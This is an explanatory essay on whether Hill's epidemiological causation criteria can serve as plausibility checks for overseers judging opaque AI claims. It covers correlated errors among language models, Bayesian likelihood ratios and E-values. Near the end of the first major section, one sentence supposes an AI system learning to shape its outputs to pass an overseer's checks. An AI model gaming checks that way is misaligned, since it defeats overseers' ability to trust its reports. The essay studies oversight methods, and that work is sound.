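# Can plausibility checks stand in for explanations when people oversee opaque AI systems?

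## What does it mean to check a claim without an explanation?

People increasingly have to act on conclusions that an AI system reached in ways they cannot follow. Epidemiologists have long faced a similar problem, because they often had to judge whether something caused a disease before anyone knew how it could. They checked whether the claim had features that true causal claims usually have, such as agreement between separate studies or more illness among people with heavier exposure. The best-known list of such features comes from *The Environment and Disease*, a 1965 lecture by the statistician Austin Bradford Hill.

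Suppose a national drug regulator runs an AI system over the health records of several million people, and the system reports that a common blood-pressure drug triples the risk of kidney disease. When the regulator's staff ask for reasons, they get a fluent paragraph that they cannot connect to any step of the analysis. This is an opaque claim, meaning a conclusion that the overseer cannot follow or does not see being reached. The regulator is the overseer here because it must decide whether to accept the claim or act on it. Some patients will stop taking a drug that protects them from strokes if the regulator warns doctors and the claim is false, and some will have kidney failure if it waits and the claim is true.

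The example is realistic. Bann, Lowther and colleagues (2025) showed in *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* that AI agents could already design and carry out epidemiological analyses, and even produce whole papers, though the quality varied.

Philosophers had already studied this kind of opacity in computer simulations. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition: a process is opaque to a person who does not know all of its elements that are relevant to justifying the result. They distinguish having access to the steps from being able to survey them, which means checking them in a finite time. A regulator could have a complete log of everything an AI system computed and still face an opaque claim, because nobody could read the log in a lifetime.

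### Four grounds for accepting a claim

The regulator might accept the claim because it has an explanation, an account of how the system reached its conclusion. The account can come from the system itself or from a tool that analyses the system's workings. A good account could show that the system had compared people on the drug with people whose blood pressure was normal, which would be a reason to reject the claim. But the regulator would also need grounds for thinking that the account matches what the system did.

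A plausibility check tests whether a claim has features that true claims usually have, without examining how the claim was derived. The items on Hill's list are all checks of this kind. For example, we can check whether patients on higher doses get more kidney disease and whether records from another country show the same pattern.

A record of past accuracy shows how reliable the source has been, but it doesn't test the particular claim. If the system flagged forty side effects in earlier years and later research confirmed thirty-five, the regulator has some reason to believe the forty-first, even if it looks odd, provided it is the same sort of claim as the others.

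Direct verification means checking whether the claim is true by a method that does not rely on the system. For the drug, that would be a trial that randomly assigns patients to this medicine or another and counts the cases of kidney disease. Once a good trial has settled the question, the other grounds add little. But kidney disease can take years to develop, and patients go on taking the drug in the meantime.

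Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studied the human version of the problem, in which a layperson must choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence the layperson might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts by third parties, signs of bias, and track records. He thought track records might be the best of the five. Even a layperson who can't judge an expert's claim when it is made may be able to use them, because claims can become easy to check with time. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to look up and see. A track record therefore depends on direct verification of earlier claims. However long a system has been in use, it has no track record if nobody has ever verified its claims.

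Plausibility checks, track records and direct verification all rely on evidence from outside the system. *Beyond transparency* (2025) makes the same distinction between justification through access to an algorithm's inner workings and justification through external signs of its reliability, such as performance measures and the competence of its builders. Durán and Formanek's list of reasons to trust an opaque simulation combines several kinds of outside evidence: formal testing, robustness analysis, the history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Overseers will combine them in practice too, but it still helps to assess each kind separately because they fail for different reasons. Even a system with an excellent record can make an implausible claim, and the lack of a record doesn't prevent a system from making a claim that fits everything doctors know.

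### How Hill came to his viewpoints

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis. *Medicine and the Public* recounts that the Medical Research Council, which funded the later research, held an informal conference on the question in February 1947. Hill, the honorary director of the council's Statistical Research Unit, gave a post there to Richard Doll, a physician. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) reports that Doll had impressed Hill by how completely he traced the men in an earlier survey.

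Doll and Hill both smoked, and tobacco was not the obvious cause of lung cancer. In *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, Doll (2000) recalled that he had thought the most likely cause was something to do with cars, either their exhaust or dust from the newly tarred roads.

Their first results appeared three years after the conference. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reports interviews with 709 hospital patients who had lung cancer and 709 others of the same sex and age group who had different diseases. Two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the other group. Among the men who smoked, 26.0% of those with lung cancer had been smoking the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those without it.

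Much of the paper deals with other ways the result could have arisen. The interviewers nearly always knew who had cancer, and might have pressed those patients harder about their smoking. But in 209 cases they believed a patient had lung cancer and the diagnosis later proved wrong. The smoking histories they recorded for these patients matched those of everyone else without the disease, so the interviewers' expectations could not account for the difference. The cancer could not have caused the smoking either, because the smoking came first. That left a confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect and so can produce an association between them. Doll and Hill could not think of one that would make people smoke and then give them lung cancer 20 to 50 years later. They concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing the disease.

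Doll and Hill reached that conclusion without knowing a mechanism. The only carcinogen anyone had found in tobacco smoke was arsenic, and the evidence that arsenic caused lung cancer was inconclusive. One finding even fit poorly with their claim, since whether patients inhaled made no apparent difference. They reported this anomaly without resolving it.

Most of the senior clinicians and cancer researchers who advised the Ministry of Health did not believe Doll and Hill. So the two ran a study of a different design. They asked British doctors about their smoking, followed the 40,000 who replied, and recorded who died and from what cause. In 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General named smoking as a cause of lung cancer in men. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) describes the five criteria that the committee had stated beforehand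 and used to judge the evidence: consistency, strength, specificity, temporal relationship and coherence. In 1965 Hill gave his lecture, which according to Doll was a write-up of the reasoning the two of them had followed in 1950.

### The nine viewpoints

Hill asked what one should consider, once chance is out of the question, before deciding that an association between an exposure and a disease is causal. He offered nine "viewpoints":

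1. Strength: how many times more common the disease is among exposed people than among others.
2. Consistency: whether different investigators, in different places and circumstances, find the same association.
3. Specificity: whether the association is confined to particular people and particular diseases.
4. Temporality: whether the exposure came before the disease.
5. Biological gradient, or dose-response: whether more exposure goes with more disease.
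6. Plausibility: whether existing biological knowledge offers a way for the exposure to produce the disease.
7. Coherence: whether the causal reading avoids serious conflict with the known facts about the disease.
8. Experiment: whether the disease becomes rarer when people reduce or remove the exposure.
9. Analogy: whether a similar exposure has a similar and well-established effect.

(A "plausibility check" in the general sense can use any of the nine. Hill's sixth viewpoint is narrower, so "mechanism" is a better name for it here. "Replication" likewise stands for what Hill called consistency, because in AI research "consistency" often means something else.)

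Hill's running example was smoking. Each year, lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 of the doctors who did not smoke. The rate was 0.57 among those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day (about 8 times as high), 1.39 among those who smoked 15 to 24 (20 times), and 2.27 among those who smoked 25 or more (32 times). A confounder could produce ratios that large only if it tracked smoking, and the amount smoked, so closely that investigators ought to be able to spot it. The statistician Jerome Cornfield had already put this argument in mathematical form. For coronary thrombosis, the smokers' death rate was at most twice the non-smokers'. Hill believed that smoking caused those deaths too, but he admitted that diet or lack of exercise could more easily explain so small a difference.

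On replication, he cited the Surgeon General's committee, which had found the association in 29 retrospective inquiries (start with patients, ask about their past) and 7 prospective ones (start with people's habits, wait for disease). The variety of methods impressed him more than the count. To show why, he borrowed an example of a study that tests whether domestic crises bring on stomach ulcers. The investigators compare ulcer patients with hernia patients and find that the ulcer patients have had more recent crises. But a man whose wife has just left him can put off a hernia operation, whereas he must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer. Repeating the study in the same form would never correct this error.

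Hill said that none of his viewpoints could give indisputable evidence for or against a cause, and that none was indispensable. Among about 1,000 nickel workers and pensioners in South Wales, 16 had died of lung cancer over ten years, compared with one expected from national rates, and 11 had died of nasal cancer, compared with a fraction of one. Hill accepted this as proof of a grave hazard, although nobody had repeated the finding elsewhere or identified the agent. He was especially wary of demanding a mechanism, because what counts as biologically plausible depends on the biology of the day. A nineteenth-century essayist had mocked the idea that a ship's passenger might blame the vermin around him for his typhus, a disease that lice do carry.

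Hill meant the viewpoints to help answer one underlying question: "is there any other way of explaining the set of facts before us", and is that other explanation at least as likely? He added that the evidence needed for action depends on the consequences of being wrong. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes.

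Later users treated the list as stricter than Hill did. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* criticizes teachers and textbooks for presenting it as a checklist, though it has no rule for deciding when a viewpoint is satisfied or for combining the results. Even sympathetic readers alter it. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, which applies the nine viewpoints to a current problem, reports that Hill exempted temporality from his statement that none is indispensable, but his text makes no such exception. The addition is understandable because a cause has to come before its effect, but investigators often cannot establish which came first.

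### The same checks on an AI system's claim

Hill considered associations that investigators had measured and could inspect. With an opaque claim, the overseer starts with the system's output and may not have the data. The overseer can then apply each check in two ways, by comparing the claim with evidence in the world, as Hill did, or by comparing AI answers with one another. The two are easy to confuse because the same words describe both.

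| Check | Against evidence in the world | Among AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more kidney disease do patients on the drug have than similar patients on another one? | How large an effect does the system report, and how confidently? |
| Replication | Do other records and other study designs show the association? | Do other AI systems make the same claim? |
| Dose-response | Do patients on higher doses fall ill more often? | Does the system predict a higher risk when someone raises the dose in the question? |
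| Mechanism | Do laboratory experiments show the drug harming kidney tissue? | Can the system describe a way in which the drug might do harm? |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit earlier trials and the known course of the disease? | Does the claim fit the system's answers to related questions? |

For strength, the tripled risk in the system's output cannot be evidence for the claim, because it is part of the claim. The regulator has evidence of strength, in Hill's sense, only after someone has counted patients. Even then, high blood pressure is an obvious confounder because it damages kidneys itself. People on the drug would have more kidney disease than the general population even if the drug were harmless, so the table compares them with patients on another blood-pressure drug.

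The same confounder can produce a dose-response pattern, because doctors may give larger doses to patients with worse blood pressure. For this reason, Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Assessing causality in epidemiology* that such patterns are weaker evidence of causation than many epidemiologists suppose. A dose-response pattern in an AI system's answers is weaker evidence still. If the predicted risk rises when someone enters a higher dose, that shows how the system responds to doses. The system may have learned the pattern from patient data, or from textbooks that say side effects generally get worse as doses rise.

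Software can carry out some of the checks directly on patient data. *Incorporating Spontaneous Reporting System Data to Aid Causal Inference* (2015) describes a classifier that searches health records for drug side effects, using features modelled on five viewpoints: strength, temporality, specificity, dose-response and experiment. The chance that it ranked a real side effect above a spurious one ranged from 0.883 to 0.937. Adding the last three viewpoints to strength and temporality significantly improved it. The checks that were hardest to automate needed information beyond the original records. The classifier left out mechanism and coherence because they require expert knowledge of a drug's chemistry and of biological pathways. A related paper, *Supervised Adverse Drug Reaction Signalling Framework Imitating Bradford Hill's Causality Considerations* (2016), left out replication as well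 and proposed getting it from a second source, such as a database of side effects reported by doctors and patients.

Confusing the two uses probably does the most harm in replication, because asking five AI systems is so much cheaper than running five studies. Goldman worked out that a second expert's agreement adds support only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word, however many followers there are and however reliable the guru is.

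Current AI models are partly independent of one another, but they share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a test question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one collection of results and 42% in another, roughly twice the baseline rate or more. The more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question on a Colombian law test picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15.

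Getting the second opinion from another company's model may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judge other models' answers, their judgments are about as correlated across providers as within one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that an OpenAI model and Anthropic's Claude models shared some errors and held them with high confidence, but it compared them on just 46 questions, too few to settle much. Tests with fixed answer options also leave models few ways to be wrong, so these percentages do not carry over directly to an open-ended claim about a drug. They are still enough to show that agreement among AI systems resembles Hill's case of the same inquiry repeated in the same form. The regulator would learn more from one analysis that applied a different method to another country's records.

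A mechanism describes how the drug might affect the kidney, whereas an explanation, in the sense used here, describes how the system arrived at its claim. A system can describe a sound biological pathway that played no part in its analysis, which would give the regulator a mechanism but no explanation. The pathway may not be good evidence about the drug either. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) examines language models that predict whether a disturbance such as a drug will change the activity of a given gene in a cell. A model could produce a convincing case for a change whenever it could connect the drug, a pathway or a disease to the gene, even when measurements showed no change. If a system can write a mechanism for almost any claim, the fact that it has written one is weak evidence for the claim. Hill, by contrast, asked whether biologists had independent knowledge to support the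 link.

A system is self-consistent if its answers to related questions don't contradict each other. If it reports that the drug triples the risk of kidney disease, and elsewhere that patients on the drug have healthier kidneys than similar patients without it, the regulator knows that something is wrong without opening any patient records. Finding no contradictions is much less informative, because a system that applies a mistaken belief consistently won't contradict itself.

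An overseer can also drift from one use to the other without noticing. Suppose the regulator decides to check the claim against the world, but asks the same AI system to find the other studies, plot the dose-response curve and summarise what biologists know about the drug. The middle column of the table then contains more of the system's answers. In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2025) proposes that language models score the outputs of other AI systems, and concedes a circularity of this kind. To avoid it in the drug case, someone who does not depend on the system has to open the records and count.

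## How much should passing a check raise an overseer's confidence?

Suppose someone has opened the records and found more kidney disease among patients on higher doses, so that the claim has passed a check. How much more confident the regulator should now be depends on how often true claims pass this check and how often false ones do. The share of false claims that pass is the check's false pass rate. Dividing the share of true claims that pass by the false pass rate gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising a belief:

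posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds describe the regulator's belief before the check, and the posterior odds describe its belief afterwards.

Suppose one in ten of the system's claims about side effects is true, and the check passes 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Of 1,000 claims, 100 are true and 90 of those pass, while 900 are false and 360 of those pass. So 90 of the 450 claims that pass are true, or 20%. Equivalently, passing multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.4 or 2.25, which raises them from 1:9 to 1:4. A claim that passes is twice as likely to be true as it was before the check, but at 20% it is still probably false.

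The regulator would have learned more from a failure. Only 10% of true claims fail the check, compared with 60% of false ones, so a failure divides the odds that the claim is true by six and lowers the probability from 10% to just under 2%. A check with these rates is much better for rejecting claims than for confirming them.

Suppose the regulator applies four checks with these same rates, and the claim passes them all. If the checks err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply to 2.25 to the fourth power, or about 25.6. This raises the probability from 10% to about 74%. If the checks always err together, any claim that passes the first will pass the other three, so the probability stays at 20%. The regulator sees four passes in either case and cannot tell from them which figure is right.

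Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, finds an informal version of this reasoning in a 1959 paper by Cornfield and five colleagues. For each kind of evidence, they asked how likely it would be if smoking caused lung cancer and how likely if it didn't. Zwahlen adds that one may multiply the ratios of these likelihoods when the sources of evidence are independent.

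### Why checks err together

Hill's example of ulcer and hernia patients shows how two studies can fail to be independent. Hernia patients put off their operations after a domestic crisis, so a study that compares them with ulcer patients will find an association between crises and ulcers even if crises do not cause ulcers. A second study of the same form will find the same association whether or not the causal claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

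Using a different method, as Hill preferred, removes only the errors that the methods don't share. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who doubted that smoking caused lung cancer, complained in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958) that later research had largely been "repetition of observations of the same kind". He suggested that a gene might both incline people to smoke and give them lung cancer, an objection that Peng Ding recounts in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Studies that followed people forward in time ruled out the possibility that cancer patients were misremembering how much they had smoked, but they didn't rule out the gene, which would have produced the association in all 36 of the inquiries that the Surgeon General's committee counted.

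Investigators can do better by checking for a result that would contradict a particular rival explanation. Joseph Berkson had objected that the follow-up studies might have started with an unrepresentative mix of people, so that smokers in them died more often even if smoking was harmless. In that case, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have narrowed over time. As Zwahlen recounts, Cornfield and his colleagues pointed out that the association was stronger in the later part of the study. If smoking were harmless and Berkson's explanation were right, the claim that smoking was harmful would probably have failed this check.

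Most pairs of checks fall somewhere between full independence and complete overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two checkers with false pass rates p₁ and p₂:

share of false claims that pass both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' errors on false claims. If each check passes 40% of false claims, two independent checks would both pass 16% of them, and two identical checks would pass 40%. At ρ = 0.25, which is about the correlation they measured between different language models' answers, both checks would pass 22%. If the checks' errors on true claims are equally correlated, passing both raises the probability that a claim is true from the prior of 10% to about 30%, compared with 36% for independent checks.

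### Asking again, and asking another model

The easiest way to check an AI system's answer is to ask the same question again. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models difficult multiple-choice science questions and collected 50 answers to each question. With the full GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

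These figures imply a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.2, which would raise a 10% prior to less than 12%. GPT-4.1's majority answer was right 48% of the time overall, so about 83% of its right answers and 71% of its wrong ones reached 80% agreement. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when prompted to reason step by step, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.9. The larger model agreed with itself more often, but its agreement was less informative. For Claude Opus 4.7, a newer Anthropic model, the ratio is about 1.3, though this is based on only 48 questions. Some of the agreement had little to do with science, because the GPT-4.1 models tended to avoid option D even after the options were shuffled.

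Every repeated answer can carry the same mistaken belief, so different models might be expected to do better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

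effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄)

where k is the number of judges and ρ̄ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the answer is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring it above about 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same average accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if they were independent. Kohli deliberately included items on which the annotators themselves disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion. But the whole panel's vote was barely more accurate than the best single judge (72.0% of items against 71.8%).

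Models can share errors because they learned from much of the same text, including its mistakes, or because one was built from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that two of Meta's models, one apparently an extension of the other, gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. None of these studies traced specific errors to specific training data, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* notes that flawed questions could also make models appear to share errors.

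Choosing models from different families does little to stop both from accepting the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity, and compared pairs drawn from 15 models. With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The gain is small because much of the joint error comes from the p₁p₂ term in the formula, which depends on how often each model is wrong and would remain even if the errors were independent. An overseer may therefore gain more from a more accurate second model than from a less similar one.

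### Cornfield's inequality

The checks described so far only shift the odds, by an amount the overseer has to estimate. Cornfield and his colleagues got a firmer result from the strength of an association by asking what a hidden factor would have to be like to account for all of it.

Suppose that smoking has no effect on lung cancer and that a factor X produces all of the excess among smokers. Let q₁ be the share of smokers who have X and q₀ the share of non-smokers, and let X multiply a person's risk by g. If we count the risk of someone without X as 1, the average risk is 1 + q₁(g − 1) among smokers and 1 + q₀(g − 1) among non-smokers. The risk ratio that investigators observe is then

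RR = [1 + q₁(g − 1)] / [1 + q₀(g − 1)]

Without the two added 1s, this would be exactly q₁/q₀. Adding 1 to the top and bottom moves the ratio towards 1, so RR cannot be larger than q₁/q₀. If smokers have nine times the risk, X must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. At most about 11% of non-smokers can then have X, because nine times any larger share would exceed 100% of smokers. For heavy smokers, whose risk Cornfield and his colleagues put at about 60 times that of non-smokers, the limit is below 2%. They argued that nobody had proposed a factor that met these conditions, and that the odds of finding one seemed very small.

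X must multiply the risk by at least nine, as well as being unevenly spread. The ratio is largest when every smoker has X and no non-smoker does, and even then it only equals g. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014) gives the classical condition with both requirements.

A factor that only just met both conditions would still fall short. Write s for q₁/q₀. For given values of s and g, the observed ratio is largest when all smokers have X, and putting q₁ = 1 into the formula gives

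RR ≤ sg / (s + g − 1)

By this bound, a factor twelve times as common among smokers would have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by 33 to produce a ninefold ratio. The least demanding case, in the sense of keeping the larger of the two numbers as small as possible, is the one where s and g are equal. Solving for their common value gives what Tyler VanderWeele and Ding named the E-value:

E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

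For a ratio of 9, this is 9 + √72, or about 17.5. A confounder can fully account for a ninefold risk only if its association with smoking or with lung cancer is at least that strong.

For the tripled risk of kidney disease, the E-value is about 5.4. Severe high blood pressure could explain the whole association only if it were at least three times as common among patients on this drug as among the comparison patients, and at least tripled the risk of kidney disease. At least one of those two ratios would also have to be about 5.4 or more. The regulator can look for both ratios in the records. For the doubled risk of coronary thrombosis that worried Hill, the E-value is only 3.4.

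The derivation above used a single factor that people either have or lack. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved the bound for confounders of any type and number. The "without assumptions" in the title refers only to confounding. The E-value still assumes that the investigators measured exposure and disease correctly, that their selection of people did not create the association, and that early disease did not change the exposure. It also requires a ratio that somebody has calculated from counted cases, not one that an AI system merely reports.

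The E-value doesn't account for chance, so analysts usually calculate a second one from the lower end of the confidence interval. *A First Course in Causal Inference* does this for an American study from 1958 with 397 cases of lung cancer among about 79,000 smokers and 51 among about 109,000 non-smokers. The risk ratio is 10.73, which gives an E-value of 20.95. The lower confidence limit is 8.02, which gives an E-value of 15.52.

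Critics object that the E-value only rewrites the risk ratio and adds no information. Ding concedes that this is partly true, but replies that the E-value has a meaning that the ratio lacks. Deciding whether a given E-value is large is a harder problem, because the confounder in question is by definition unmeasured. What counts as large also depends on what the investigators have already adjusted for, so E-values from different studies are not directly comparable. Some investigators treat each known confounder in turn as if it were unmeasured, to see how strong such factors tend to be, but Ding knows of no formal justification for doing so.

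In Bayesian terms, the inequality shows what contributes to the false pass rate of a strong association. A ninefold risk can be spurious only if the investigators missed a factor of the required strength, or if the study went wrong in one of the other ways. Specialists can argue about how likely those failures are, which they can't do when the objection is only that there might be something else.

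### How epidemiologists now read the viewpoints

Modern causal inference starts from the comparison between what happened to people who were exposed and what would have happened to the same people if they had not been. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so investigators use an unexposed group as a substitute, and the main question is whether the comparison is fair. Shimonovich and colleagues examined Hill's nine viewpoints using three tools that develop this idea: causal diagrams, in which arrows show what may influence what; "causal pies", which are sets of factors that together suffice to produce a disease; and GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of a body of medical evidence. The table summarizes their conclusions.

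| Viewpoint | Modern reading | How a false claim can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Compare the ratio with the confounding that may remain after adjustment | A strong confounder went unmeasured |
| Replication | Count unexplained disagreement against the claim | Every study has the same bias |
| Specificity | Look for effects that only a confounder could produce | Suitable comparisons are hard to find |
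| Temporality | Ask whether early disease could have changed the exposure | The disease began long before its diagnosis |
| Dose-response | Ask whether a confounder also rises with the dose | It does |
| Mechanism | Set out each assumed step so that others can dispute it | The steps rest on belief instead of data |
| Coherence | No clear use | It is hard to tell apart from mechanism |
| Experiment | Randomise, so that the groups are comparable | In a "natural" experiment, exposure was not really random |
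| Analogy | No clear use, except to suggest hypotheses | The similar case may work differently |

GRADE's treatment of replication fits the arithmetic above. Unexplained disagreement between studies lowers the rating, but agreement does not raise it, since a shared bias can also make studies agree. In the causal-pie model, the same exposure can produce a large ratio in one population and a small one in another, depending on how common the other causes of the disease are, so a weak association may still be causal.

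Specificity, Hill's third viewpoint, has changed the most. Few exposures have a single effect, so a strict reading of it would reject many true claims. Shimonovich and colleagues suggest replacing it with a negative control, an outcome that the exposure cannot cause but the suspected confounder can. Their example is a study of whether alcohol leads to active tuberculosis, with overcrowded housing as the confounder. Head lice can serve as the negative control because overcrowding spreads them and alcohol does not. If drinkers still have more lice after investigators adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment has probably failed, and the tuberculosis result is suspect too. The regulator could use retinal damage in the same way, since high blood pressure causes it and the drug presumably does not. If patients on the drug have more retinal damage than the comparison patients, the two groups probably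 differ in blood pressure.

Miao (2025), in *Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies*, turns the viewpoint into a statistical test for data on several exposures and several outcomes. In its simplest version, there is one hidden confounder, and each observed association is the sum of a causal effect and a bias. The bias is the product of two numbers, one for the exposure's link to the confounder and one for the outcome's. If confounding alone produced the associations, and drug A's association with one disease was twice drug B's, then it would be twice B's for every other disease too. Suppose A's association is twice B's for most diseases but ten times B's for kidney disease. The confounder alone cannot have produced all of these associations, so at least one of them must include a causal effect.

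The test assumes an upper limit on how many of the exposures affect the outcome, and another on how many outcomes the exposures affect. These limits can be loose. If three of ten exposures affect an outcome, it is enough to assume that no more than eight do. Miao's assumption concerns causal effects, whereas Hill's version concerned the associations that investigators observe. Smoking as a whole would fit such an assumption badly because it causes so many diseases. But Miao points out that tobacco smoke contains more than 7,000 chemicals, some of them linked to particular cancers, so measuring exposures more finely can make the assumption more believable. When the assumption holds, the test controls the rate of false positives, which few of the other viewpoints can do.

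### What the overseer has to know

At most 100% of true claims can pass a check, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the false pass rate. A check that passes 40% of false claims can multiply the odds by at most 2.5, even if it passes every true one. To go from a 10% prior to 90% confidence, an overseer must multiply the odds by 81, which requires a check or set of checks that passes no more than about 1.2% of false claims. For a set, this rate is the share of false claims that pass every check, and the overseer can't calculate it by multiplying the separate rates unless the checks' errors are independent.

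The rate also has to come from claims of the same kind. When Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge simple statements, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two, typically less than 3% of the statements both models accepted were false. On three other sets of claims that involved judging passages of text, the figure was between 8% and 37%. Half of the claims in every set were false, so the difference came from how often the models accepted true and false claims. The regulator would need a rate measured on claims about drug side effects, including some that later research had shown to be false. The rate would also have to be measured on a system that had not learned to shape its outputs to pass the check.

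## How well have these checks separated true from false claims in epidemiology?

To measure a check's false pass rate, researchers need a set of claims already sorted into true and false by some method other than the check. Epidemiologists rarely have such a set, because they seldom learn for certain that an association is not causal. Researchers have therefore had to test Hill's viewpoints against substitutes for the truth, such as expert panels' verdicts, lists of known drug side effects, and randomized trials.

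### Predicting a cancer agency's verdicts

Swaen and van Amelsvoort (2009), in *A weight of evidence approach to causal inference*, tried to work out how much weight each of the nine viewpoints deserves. They took 159 agents that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had placed in its two highest categories, Group 1 ("carcinogenic to humans") and Group 2A ("probably carcinogenic to humans"). For each agent, they estimated the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the evidence satisfied each viewpoint. They then used discriminant analysis, a statistical method that finds the weights that best separate two groups. The resulting formula matched IARC's classification for 130 of the 159 agents (82%).

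Ierardi, Urban and Marsh (2021), in *A quantitative weight of evidence assessment of Hill's guidelines for causal inference*, reprint the weights. The formula gives each agent one score per category, and the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds that the agent belongs in Group 1. From this we can calculate how much the odds change when the rating for one viewpoint goes from 0% to 100% and the others stay the same:

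| Viewpoint | Odds of Group 1 multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Strength | 74 |
| Replication | 9.6 |
| Experiment | 4.5 |
| Mechanism | 3.8 |
| Specificity | 3.0 |
| Coherence | 1.5 |
| Dose-response | 1.0 |
| Analogy | 0.75 |
| Temporality | 0.54 |

Strength matters by far the most, and dose-response makes no difference. The figure for temporality is odd, since good evidence that the exposure came first can hardly count against the exposure being a cause. Perhaps nearly every agent was rated highly on temporality, so the weight depends on a few exceptions.

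The 82% is less impressive than it looks. According to *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer*, IARC now lists 135 agents in Group 1 and 98 in Group 2A, so Group 1 holds 58% of the combined total. If the share was similar in 2009, someone who guessed Group 1 every time would have got about 92 of the 159 agents right. Swaen and van Amelsvoort also appear to have tested the formula on the same agents they used to derive it, which usually makes a formula seem more accurate than it is.

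A bigger problem is that the collection contained no claims known to be false. IARC considered every one of the 159 agents at least a probable cause of cancer. The two categories differ largely in how good the evidence is. IARC's panels call the human evidence for a particular cancer "sufficient" when they can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence, and "limited" when they see a credible association but can't rule those out. They then combine it with evidence from animals and on mechanisms. So the formula predicts how convincing a panel found the evidence, and we can't use it to estimate how often a false claim would pass.

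The panels were also using much the same criteria. *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach*, a European Food Safety Authority document, lists IARC's scheme among those whose factors often derive from Hill's criteria. *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* describes epidemiologists using these criteria to judge human evidence on carcinogens, and calls reproducible findings one of the strongest arguments for causation. If panels give weight to strength and replication, a formula trained on their verdicts will too, whether or not those verdicts are correct.

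Some later users have nevertheless treated the formula's output as the probability that a claim is true. Ierardi and colleagues, who worked for the consultancy Cardno ChemRisk, applied it to the claim that cosmetic talc causes mesothelioma. This cancer is strongly linked to asbestos and is the subject of lawsuits across the United States. They rated strength at 20%, replication and mechanism at 0%, and temporality at 100%, and calculated a 1.29% probability of causation. When they varied their ratings, the result ranged from 0.73% to 3.96%.

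But an agent rated 0% on all nine viewpoints would still get 0.9%, and that score would mean only that it resembled Group 2A agents more than Group 1 agents. Swaen and van Amelsvoort also called assigning the ratings a "purely subjective exercise". The studies behind the talc ratings are more informative than the percentage. They found one confirmed mesothelioma among 4,151 talc miners and millers, where about 3.3 were expected. That counts against a large risk, but with so few expected cases it can't exclude a modest one.

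### How epidemiologists weigh the evidence

Holman and colleagues (2001), in *A psychometric experiment in causal inference*, used invented evidence instead of expert panels. They had 159 epidemiologists in Australia and New Zealand each read 12 computer-generated summaries of research on a chemical and a disease. The summaries varied in 19 characteristics, and the epidemiologists decided in each case whether the chemical was a cause of the disease.

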